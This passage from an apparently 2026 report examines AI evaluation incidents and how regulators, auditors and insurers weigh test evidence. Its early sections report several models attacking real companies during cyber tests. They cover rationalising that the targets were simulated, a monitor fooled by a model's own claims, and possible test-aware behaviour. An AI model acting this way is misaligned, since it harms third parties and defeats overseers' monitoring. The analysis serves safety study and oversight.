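Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period they could investigate and had the right to remove confidential information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes this. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, so they can't confirm its account of the missed signs. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material in about 1,300 very long transcripts. This affects their conclusions about why the agents in the incident acted more than it affects their count of messages.

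### One contractor and four AI companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found six runs in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run dated from April, and all six used test environments built by the contractor Irregular.

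Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and the task of retrieving a flag from another machine. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the internet connection was open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models did not have to break out of their environment.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a scenario in which the model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company but overlooked a little-known website that already used it. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows. In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program on a public software registry. The program was available for about an hour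 and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, where the model then gained further access. A third model, an internal research system, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before publication had noticed anything. An AI company that waits for complaints will therefore miss some of the harm its tests cause.

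Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the other affected developers before the end of the month. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* relays a report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into an unnamed company's systems and changed something there. Meta promised a full account and blamed a configuration error by Irregular, an explanation also reported in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026).

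Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had accessed the systems of three companies in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the model guessed passwords in one run and found exposed login details in two others. Google says that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that it did no damage. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google saw no need to tell the public because the model had stopped. However, the model had already gained access by then, and the companies had an interest in knowing that their login details were exposed. Google says it told them.

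| Incident | Who noticed it | When the developer knew | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic, in its review | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Anthropic, in a later search | August | 9 September |
| Meta's incident | Irregular, after Anthropic's warning | Late July | By 6 August |
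| Google's three companies | Irregular, after Anthropic's warning | Late July | 18 September |

The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* differs from the last row, reporting that Google said it had detected the incidents itself in July. In both versions, Google waited about seven weeks and spoke only after the press had found out.

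OpenAI also disclosed incidents in tests run by Irregular, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the public mistook one supplier's fault for four companies losing control of their models. That correction is fair, and it shows how a shared supplier can spread one mistake across an industry. But Irregular goes too far when it traces the issue to a single test scenario. Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios, and only one depended on the unlucky company name, while the fault they had in common was the open internet connection.

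### Anthropic's second explanation

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models had apparently mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic also noted, with some caution, that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own situation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and added more evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning,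 meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and partly to recklessness.

The newest model's good behaviour may have been luck. When Anthropic restarted it from the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. A company that changed its view of a model because of one reassuring incident could easily be wrong, just as a buyer could be if they trusted a short test.

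Anthropic's checks before release had shown no sign of misconduct this serious. They had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted targets. This gap in content validity would have been hard to see beforehand. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because it was simulated, nobody knows how often they would do the same to a real company.

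Another disclosure in October concerned Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested. If recognition is the reason, the 30% figure is probably too low for real use.

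A second AI system reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. When Anthropic tried other controls on the transcripts, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the cyber safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three July incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that blocks an attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also describes procedures for verifying that an environment is sealed, which might have prevented all the incidents at Irregular.

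Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything. That is probably true when a bank uses Claude to summarise loan files, but it is less reassuring when the bank's security team has a model attack the bank's own network to find weaknesses. The team would need to limit which machines the model can reach, not just tell it which ones to leave alone.

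METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. The agreement, announced on 9 September, ran for an initial eight weeks and allowed for an extension. As of early December, METR did not appear to have published its findings.

### How often tests cause harm

Each of these reports shows that a particular failure can happen, and the better ones explain how. One case is enough to show a company that it should check whether its test environment is connected to the internet. Estimating how often such failures happen is much harder.

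Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Even at that rate, they would not be rare for an AI company, because Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If it ran 5,000, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of an incident, the chance of at least one incident would be about 39%.

Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That total includes every run in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, so the rate for the faulty scenarios alone may be much higher. If 2,000 of the runs had used those scenarios, for example, the rate would be about one in 333.

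The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look. Anthropic's first review missed a group of transcripts from runs that the company didn't realise had internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious. This search is much better evidence than the first review, though it relied on an Anthropic model to judge the conduct of other Anthropic models.

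Other companies may not have searched as widely, or may not publish what they find. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites. OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it. METR (2026) scanned its own evaluations and at first found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them. But METR had documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, as The Decoder reports, and wants developers to log all of them systematically. Outsiders could calculate how often incidents occur from such logs and the number of runs in each type of test, but not from only the incidents that companies choose to announce.

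### The warning to British financial firms

In April 2026, evaluators reported results for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. The following month, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury urged financial firms, in a joint statement on frontier models, to consider automated and AI-enabled defences. The test had thus become a reason for banks to change their defences. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test could support only part of the statement's warning, but the authorities may also have had unpublished evidence.

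Firms might have bought tools they didn't need and taken engineers off more urgent work if the tests had overstated what the models could do, or kept patching too slowly if the tests had understated it. A hypothetical bank might spend £4 million a year on faster patching and automated detection, which would reduce its expected losses by £20 million if the warning is right and by nothing if it is wrong. The spending is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 20% chance of being right (4/20). The authorities could therefore be right to issue the warning even if they were quite unsure of the test results.

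That calculation assumes the bank has enough engineers to fix the flaws it finds. If it had too few, and its expected losses fell by only £5 million, the warning would need to be at least 80% likely to be right.

The joint statement probably contributed to the fear of AI-related cyber threats that British firms reported in the Bank's October survey, but so did other events. A bank's board that read about Hugging Face in July would have learned, without a regulator's warning, that AI agents could attack a company.

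### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous capabilities on a scale whose highest level is "Critical". On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach that level for cyber attacks. On 1 September it made Astra its first model with a Critical cyber rating. It began releasing the model two days later, but the general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got its full cyber abilities. OpenAI said it planned to widen access. It had also tightened security in its own research systems, partly because of Astra's capabilities and partly because of the Hugging Face incident.

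If the rating is too high, OpenAI is needlessly withholding a useful tool from defenders. Hugging Face's experience in July suggests how this could hinder them, although it involved other models. To reconstruct the attack, its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events containing real attack commands. They first tried leading commercial models, but the requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

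The safeguards did limited damage because Hugging Face has the equipment and expertise to run a large model itself. A small insurer might have neither during an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted security users, but only after the attack. Such restrictions do less harm if hospitals, banks and software maintainers can get approval in advance.

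If the rating had been too low, OpenAI might have sold the same abilities to anyone with an account, including criminals. Withdrawing access after the first attacks would not have recovered stolen data. A company that restricts a model too much can relax the rules as evidence comes in. This is a good argument for caution at release, but a weaker one for keeping a restriction in place for months without checking whom it shuts out.

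The value of the restriction also depends on which other models attackers can get. OpenAI expects many others, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If so, restricting Astra can only give defenders more time. They will benefit only if they can use that time to repair software, and repair was the bottleneck in Project Glasswing.

### Whether the warnings were overstated

Some criticism concerns the developers' claims about particular models. If Bruce Schneier is right that Mythos is no better at finding flaws than other models, Anthropic exaggerated its lead, but the joint statement was about frontier models in general. Attackers would also have a wider choice of capable models, so his objection is no reason for banks to relax their defences.

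Irregular thinks the incident in its own tests reveals nothing notable about any one model, because the real website with the unlucky name lacked several common protections and most frontier models could easily break into it. Irregular has an interest in blaming a set-up error, but Anthropic also reports that its models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. These incidents are weak evidence of a new danger to a well-defended bank. They are more worrying for small companies with poor security, since an attacker would no longer need much skill to break in.

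OpenAI replies that the Hugging Face incident shows that abilities measured in tests carry over to real systems. This is the best answer to the objection that the simulated network had no defenders, because Hugging Face had people and software watching for intruders. OpenAI's agents still found previously unknown flaws, took credentials and reached several internal clusters before the company stopped them.

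But the attack is a poor model of ordinary crime. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards, given them a great deal of computing power and run so many that hundreds could work on one target. Few criminals could afford this at present. OpenAI also benefits commercially when people believe its models are exceptionally capable, even if it did not want to demonstrate this through an attack.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion within days, and its staff contained it before they knew who was responsible. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing for weeks or months. A firm deciding how seriously to take the warnings could start by finding out whether it would detect an intrusion as quickly as Hugging Face did, for instance by having a trusted tester break in unannounced and recording how long its staff take to notice.

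## What rules, auditors and insurers accept as proof

A bank that relies on an AI tool may have to convince a supervisor, an auditor or an insurer that the tool works. Much of the evidence it can offer comes from its own staff or the tool's vendor. In the United States, the main description of good evidence for banks is guidance issued on 17 April 2026 by the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

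### The guidance on model risk

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from models. Under that definition, the eleven payments Mr H had to make by hand would count mainly because they cost Kroo £40.

The agencies count only complex quantitative methods as models. The guidance doesn't cover a fixed rule such as "hold every payment above £5,000 to a new recipient", although it may block more customers than a statistical model does. A model's risk depends on its complexity, assumptions and data, on how much business relies on its output, and on what the bank uses it for, so even an accurate model can be very risky if used for the wrong purpose.

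Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran.
- **Outcomes analysis:** validators compare the model's output with what actually happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when its products, customers or markets change.

The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. A validator who finds a serious error but can't get managers to act on it doesn't meet the last condition.

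These principles also apply to models that a bank buys. The agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but they still advise the bank to understand the product's design and performance, have its own staff or an outside party validate it, and keep comparing its output with real outcomes. This would be a higher standard than the vendor assurances many British firms rely on. But the guidance is less demanding than the 2011 version it replaced, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The old version told banks to get evidence from vendors about how they had developed a model, plan for losing the vendor, and review every model at least once a year. The new one sets no schedule for reviews.

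The agencies state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who finds an untested credit model may therefore have to show that it has made the bank's lending unsafe, which is much harder before the loans go bad. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has objected to recent policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers, which she thinks leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats.

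The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Most American banks are smaller than that, but they may get similar questions from their state. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI.

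### A fraud tool put through validation

Suppose a vendor sells a tool in which a language model reads a payment's details and the customer's file, then outputs "block" or "allow" with a reason. SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI, but a bank could still put the tool through the three parts of validation, and each part could miss a serious fault.

The bank would start with conceptual soundness. If the vendor built the tool on another company's model, it may not know what data that model was trained on, so it can't rule out that the data included the scams in its test. The tool's written reasons aren't enough to show that the design is sound, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

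The agencies suggest comparing a model with others when its theory is hard to assess. This comparison can mislead if the bank measures agreement across all payments. In the earlier payment example, a tool that allowed everything would agree with the vendor's detector on about 99% of payments. The bank would learn more by comparing the systems on payments that at least one of them had flagged.

For outcomes analysis, the bank could run the tool on past payments. But if the bank gives the tool each customer's current file, some files will contain a note that the customer later reported a fraud, which reveals the answer. A classical model that uses only the amount, time and recipient couldn't use that note, but a language model reads whatever text the bank provides. The bank therefore has to reconstruct each file as it was when the customer made the payment.

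Some victims take months to realise that they have lost money. Suppose a bank tests a fraud-detection tool on payments that include 1,000 frauds, of which customers have reported 600. The tool flagged 540 of those, so its sensitivity appears to be 90%. The other 400 are investment scams whose victims still expect a profit. The tool flagged only 100 of these, so its true sensitivity is 64%. The bank will also count those 100 correct flags as false alerts until the victims come forward.

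Monitoring has to catch changes that the vendor makes later. The bank could keep a set of known frauds and run them through the tool after every update. A set of 20 would be too small, because a tool whose sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80% would still catch at least 18 of them about one time in five. With 400 frauds, it would catch about 320 instead of 360, which is hard to mistake for chance. However, the bank needs to know when an update has happened, and the set will become contaminated if the vendor uses the test payments for training.

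Effective challenge is difficult for a product like this because the people who understand the tool best work for the vendor, and the bank's independent experts may not be allowed to see how it works. An outside tester with access to both the tool and the bank's payments could help, if the bank has agreed beforehand what result would stop the purchase.

### Why the agencies left out generative AI

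The agencies exclude generative AI and agents from the guidance in a footnote to SR 26-2. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), gives the same reason as the footnote, that the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". Commentators in American Banker have added other reasons. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology changes too quickly for any fixed framework, and that the agencies now also recognise the risk of not using models. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, says that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment.

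The same article criticises the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. The old guidance assumed each model had an owner, a validator and a performance threshold. When several AI agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, and a mistake may pass through several of them before anyone notices. Even if every agent has an owner, a bank can have nobody responsible for the final decision.

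The agencies' reason justifies dropping a yearly review, which would be of little use for a model that changes every month. It is a weaker reason for leaving out outcomes analysis, since a bank can count missed frauds without knowing how the tool works. The exclusion is also awkward when a language model summarises a customer's messages and the summary feeds into a statistical fraud score. The guidance then covers the score but not the summary, even though an error in the summary could make the score wrong.

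Banks still have general duties to manage the risks of excluded tools, and examiners are asking about these tools. In October 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three agencies were asking banks what limits their AI agents have, whether the banks can trace the agents' decisions, and how they would shut the agents down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

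The OCC promised in April that the agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information about model risk and banks' use of AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. In a separate request, the FDIC has asked for comments on its technology examinations, including how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of new technology from controlled experiments.

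On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system by the consequences of failure and by how much it is allowed to do on its own, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This approach is more sensible than the boundary in SR 26-2, which leaves out both kinds of system.

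Parts of the OCC's framework would help with the fraud tool. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks validating a system once may not be enough when a vendor can change it or when its answers vary. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) adds that a bank may describe what a system is allowed to do in terms it can test. For example, the bank could write "may block payments above $500 but may never release one" instead of "helps to prevent fraud", which it can't test.

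In *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), Greenberg Traurig expects closer attention to high-consequence uses, including systems that release payments held for suspected fraud. Released money may be impossible to recover. The OCC also warns that human review may be ineffective if staff have too many cases. For example, a reviewer who has to approve 600 releases in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each.

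Banks remain responsible for the tools they buy, even when a vendor builds its product on a model from another company that has no contract with the bank. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the OCC draws attention to changes in vendors' AI functions, notice of incidents, and who pays for a model's errors. A bank could ask for advance notice of every update, which would solve one monitoring problem.

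Like SR 26-2, however, the framework imposes no requirements, and the OCC says banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. The framework sets no minimum sample size or acceptable error rate, so two examiners could reach different conclusions about the same test, and a bank can't cite a figure to prove it has done enough.

Federal rules on vendors may also become more flexible. On 11 September 2026 the federal banking agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third parties, which they say banks had come to treat as a checklist, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The article suggests that banks consider sharing vendor assessments. Small banks could then afford a much better test than any of them could run alone, but any mistake in it would affect them all, and each bank would still need to test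 the tool on its own customers. The agencies have given the public more time to respond, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

### Rules for credit and insurance

The European Union's AI Act goes further than SR 26-2 because its duties are binding. It classes AI as high-risk when companies use it to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for people's life or health insurance. The duties for these systems now start in December 2027. The credit category excludes AI used to detect financial fraud, so it would not cover the fraud tool above.

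The provider, normally the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must test it. The data it uses must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places customers will apply the system to. A vendor that tested a credit model only on Spanish borrowers would have trouble justifying its sale to a Finnish bank. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions and keep technical documents for the authorities.

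Providers of credit and insurance systems check their own compliance, and no outside body has to repeat the tests. A bank or insurer must assess the system's effects on people's rights before first using it and notify the authority of the result. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the decision but has no general right to see the tests.

US states regulate insurers, and their supervisors work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC has developed an AI evaluation tool, which several states began trying out in 2026. The tool is a set of questions about how widely an insurer uses AI, how it governs its systems, how it tests the riskiest ones, and where their data come from. The insurer or its vendor tests the systems, and supervisors normally keep the answers confidential. Supervisors can spot an insurer that has done no tests, but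 they may not notice a bad test unless they ask for the underlying results.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its detailed rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. A lender using a language model can test the model's stated reasons by changing the applicant's file. If the model gives a short work history as the reason for a refusal, the lender can lengthen the history in the file and run the model again. An unchanged decision doesn't prove that the reason was false, since the applicant may have several problems, but if decisions rarely change in such tests, the model is probably giving the wrong reasons.

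Regulation B also has an unusually clear testing rule, which applies only to lenders that use age to predict repayment in a scoring system. The system must be statistically sound, and it may not count old age against an applicant. A lender that buys a system and can't at first validate it on its own borrowers must do so once it has enough experience with them. If the system fails, the lender can no longer use age in it to predict repayment. Few other rules require a company to repeat a vendor's test on its own customers.

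Regulation B protects some test results from disclosure. If a lender sends people posing as applicants to its branches and corrects any likely violation it finds, authorities and applicants generally can't use the results against it. The protection doesn't cover an analysis of the lender's existing loan files, which a lender would need to find indirect effects like those alleged at Earnest. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, moved to end liability under it for such unintended effects. This reduces lenders' incentive to look for them, though states can still act under their own laws.

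| Rule | Who tests | On what data | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | The bank or an outside party it chooses | Development data and the bank's own outcomes | The bank, and examiners who ask |
| EU AI Act | The provider | Data representative of the intended users and places | Authorities on request; the bank or insurer gets accuracy figures |
| NAIC tool | The insurer or its vendor | The insurer describes its data; the tool sets no standard test | State supervisors |
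| Regulation B, scoring systems that use age | The lender, or at first the vendor | Past applicants, and eventually the lender's own | The lender, and authorities that investigate; applicants see only reasons for refusal |

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

None of these rules requires that someone other than the seller or the user choose the tester. Some states want independent evaluators to check the developers of AI models. In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813, which deals with standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, he also asked a group of experts whether evaluators should have to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems,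 and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Illinois legislators have taken up outside audits in a bill, SB 315.

How an audit is defined matters more than whether the evaluator is registered. Unless the definition requires a minimum level of testing, a registered evaluator can ask a model 50 easy questions and call it an audit, and a bank that sees only the certificate can't tell how little the evaluator tested.

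Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate for contracts and access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both laws, has heard from evaluators that they are careful about what they say because they want to be given access again. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

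A developer that shops around for evaluators can get a misleading result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of five evaluators has an independent 20% chance of missing it. If the developer hires all five, it has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting at least one favourable report, which it can publish while withholding the rest. If someone else picks one evaluator and publishes the report whatever the result, the chance of a favourable report is 20%.

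Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Evaluators would then depend less on favourable reports to win their next contract, but a developer could still limit a critical evaluator's access. To prevent this, more than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking that several groups get the same access as the developer's own safety staff, keep full editorial control, and disclose conflicts of interest. Under those terms, OpenAI could not have removed material from the outside report on the Hugging Face attack simply because it was confidential. A developer would reasonably object to publishing material that would help an attacker, so evaluators would need a way to withhold such details without letting the developer choose what to hide.

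Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that if audits are compulsory, companies that want only to satisfy the law will tend to do the minimum, and evaluators may find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent audits that are just for show. Both may be right, because a law can require a particular test but can't easily make a company look for problems the test leaves out. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the work, which would make a superficial audit embarrassing for the evaluator.

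Even a good audit of a frontier model would only partly help a bank. For example, it could show that the model is easy to manipulate, but not how often a fraud tool built on that model blocks the bank's customers.

### What insurers cover

Insurance may not cover a company's losses when it relies on a flawed AI test. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk's ISO unit to exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, according to an opinion article in American Banker. The wording is optional, so two companies with otherwise similar policies may have different cover.

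General liability insurance mainly covers outsiders' claims for injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, typically including false arrest. It wouldn't normally cover a bank's losses from bad loans or missed frauds, even without an AI exclusion. An exclusion limited to generative AI would not clearly apply to a shop that detained the wrong customer after a face recognition alert, because that software doesn't generate text or images. A company needs to check which policy would cover each kind of mistake before considering the exclusion.

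The vendor may not pay much either. According to the same article, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. In the earlier payment example, the bank was almost $1 million worse off than it expected from the vendor's test. If it paid the vendor $200,000 a year, it could recover at most $200,000, about a fifth of the shortfall.

Insurers set premiums by estimating how often losses will occur and how large they will be, then adding their costs and a margin. They have few past claims involving AI on which to base those estimates. The article cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. An insurer couldn't calculate a premium from that figure because it doesn't include the number of companies using the technology or the size of the payouts.

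Insurers have to rely on tests, and a short test leaves a wide range of possible prices. Suppose an AI agent will decide 100,000 refunds a year, each mistake costs $200, and the agent made no mistakes in 300 test cases. By the rule of three, its failure rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean $200,000 in losses a year, but it could also be 0.05%, which would mean $10,000. An insurer can respond by charging more, limiting the total payout or asking for a longer test.

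Shared models are harder to insure. If 100 companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, the insurer should expect to pay $1 million that year, and the chance of six or more losses is below one in 1,000. If all 100 use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the expected payment is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $100 million. Testing each company's system separately won't reduce that risk if every test misses the same fault.

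Some insurers sell cover for AI that performs badly. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered it since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began offering it with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Both assess a system's performance before covering it, and a policy may pay if performance later falls below an agreed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance for AI agents to a certificate, AIUC-1, which requires technical tests and a review of the applicant's controls.

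An inflated test score can make such a policy pay for a testing error rather than a decline in performance. Suppose the policy pays when the specificity of a bank's fraud tool falls below 98%. The tool scored 99% in testing, but its true specificity was 97% from the start. Unless the policy covers only deterioration, the bank may have a claim in the first month even though the tool has not got worse. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to check whether the score is too high, and the vendor usually does not. But an insurer that also sells certificates may be tempted to make them easy to get.

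A flawed test can also reduce the payout on an ordinary claim. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, a business must present its risk fairly when it buys insurance, and the facts it states must be substantially correct. If it gets an important fact wrong without being deliberate or reckless, and the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, the insurer can reduce the payout in proportion. Suppose a bank stated that its tool had 99% specificity and paid a premium of £20,000, but the insurer would have charged £50,000 had it known the true figure was 97%. The insurer could then pay only 40% of a claim, or £400,000 of a £1 million loss. If the insurer would have refused to cover the bank at all, it could pay nothing and return the premium.

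The bank can lower this risk by describing the evidence accurately, for example by writing "the vendor's March test found 99% specificity" instead of "the tool has 99% specificity". If the test was flawed, only the first statement may still be true. The bank would still have to disclose any worse results of its own that would influence the insurer's decision.
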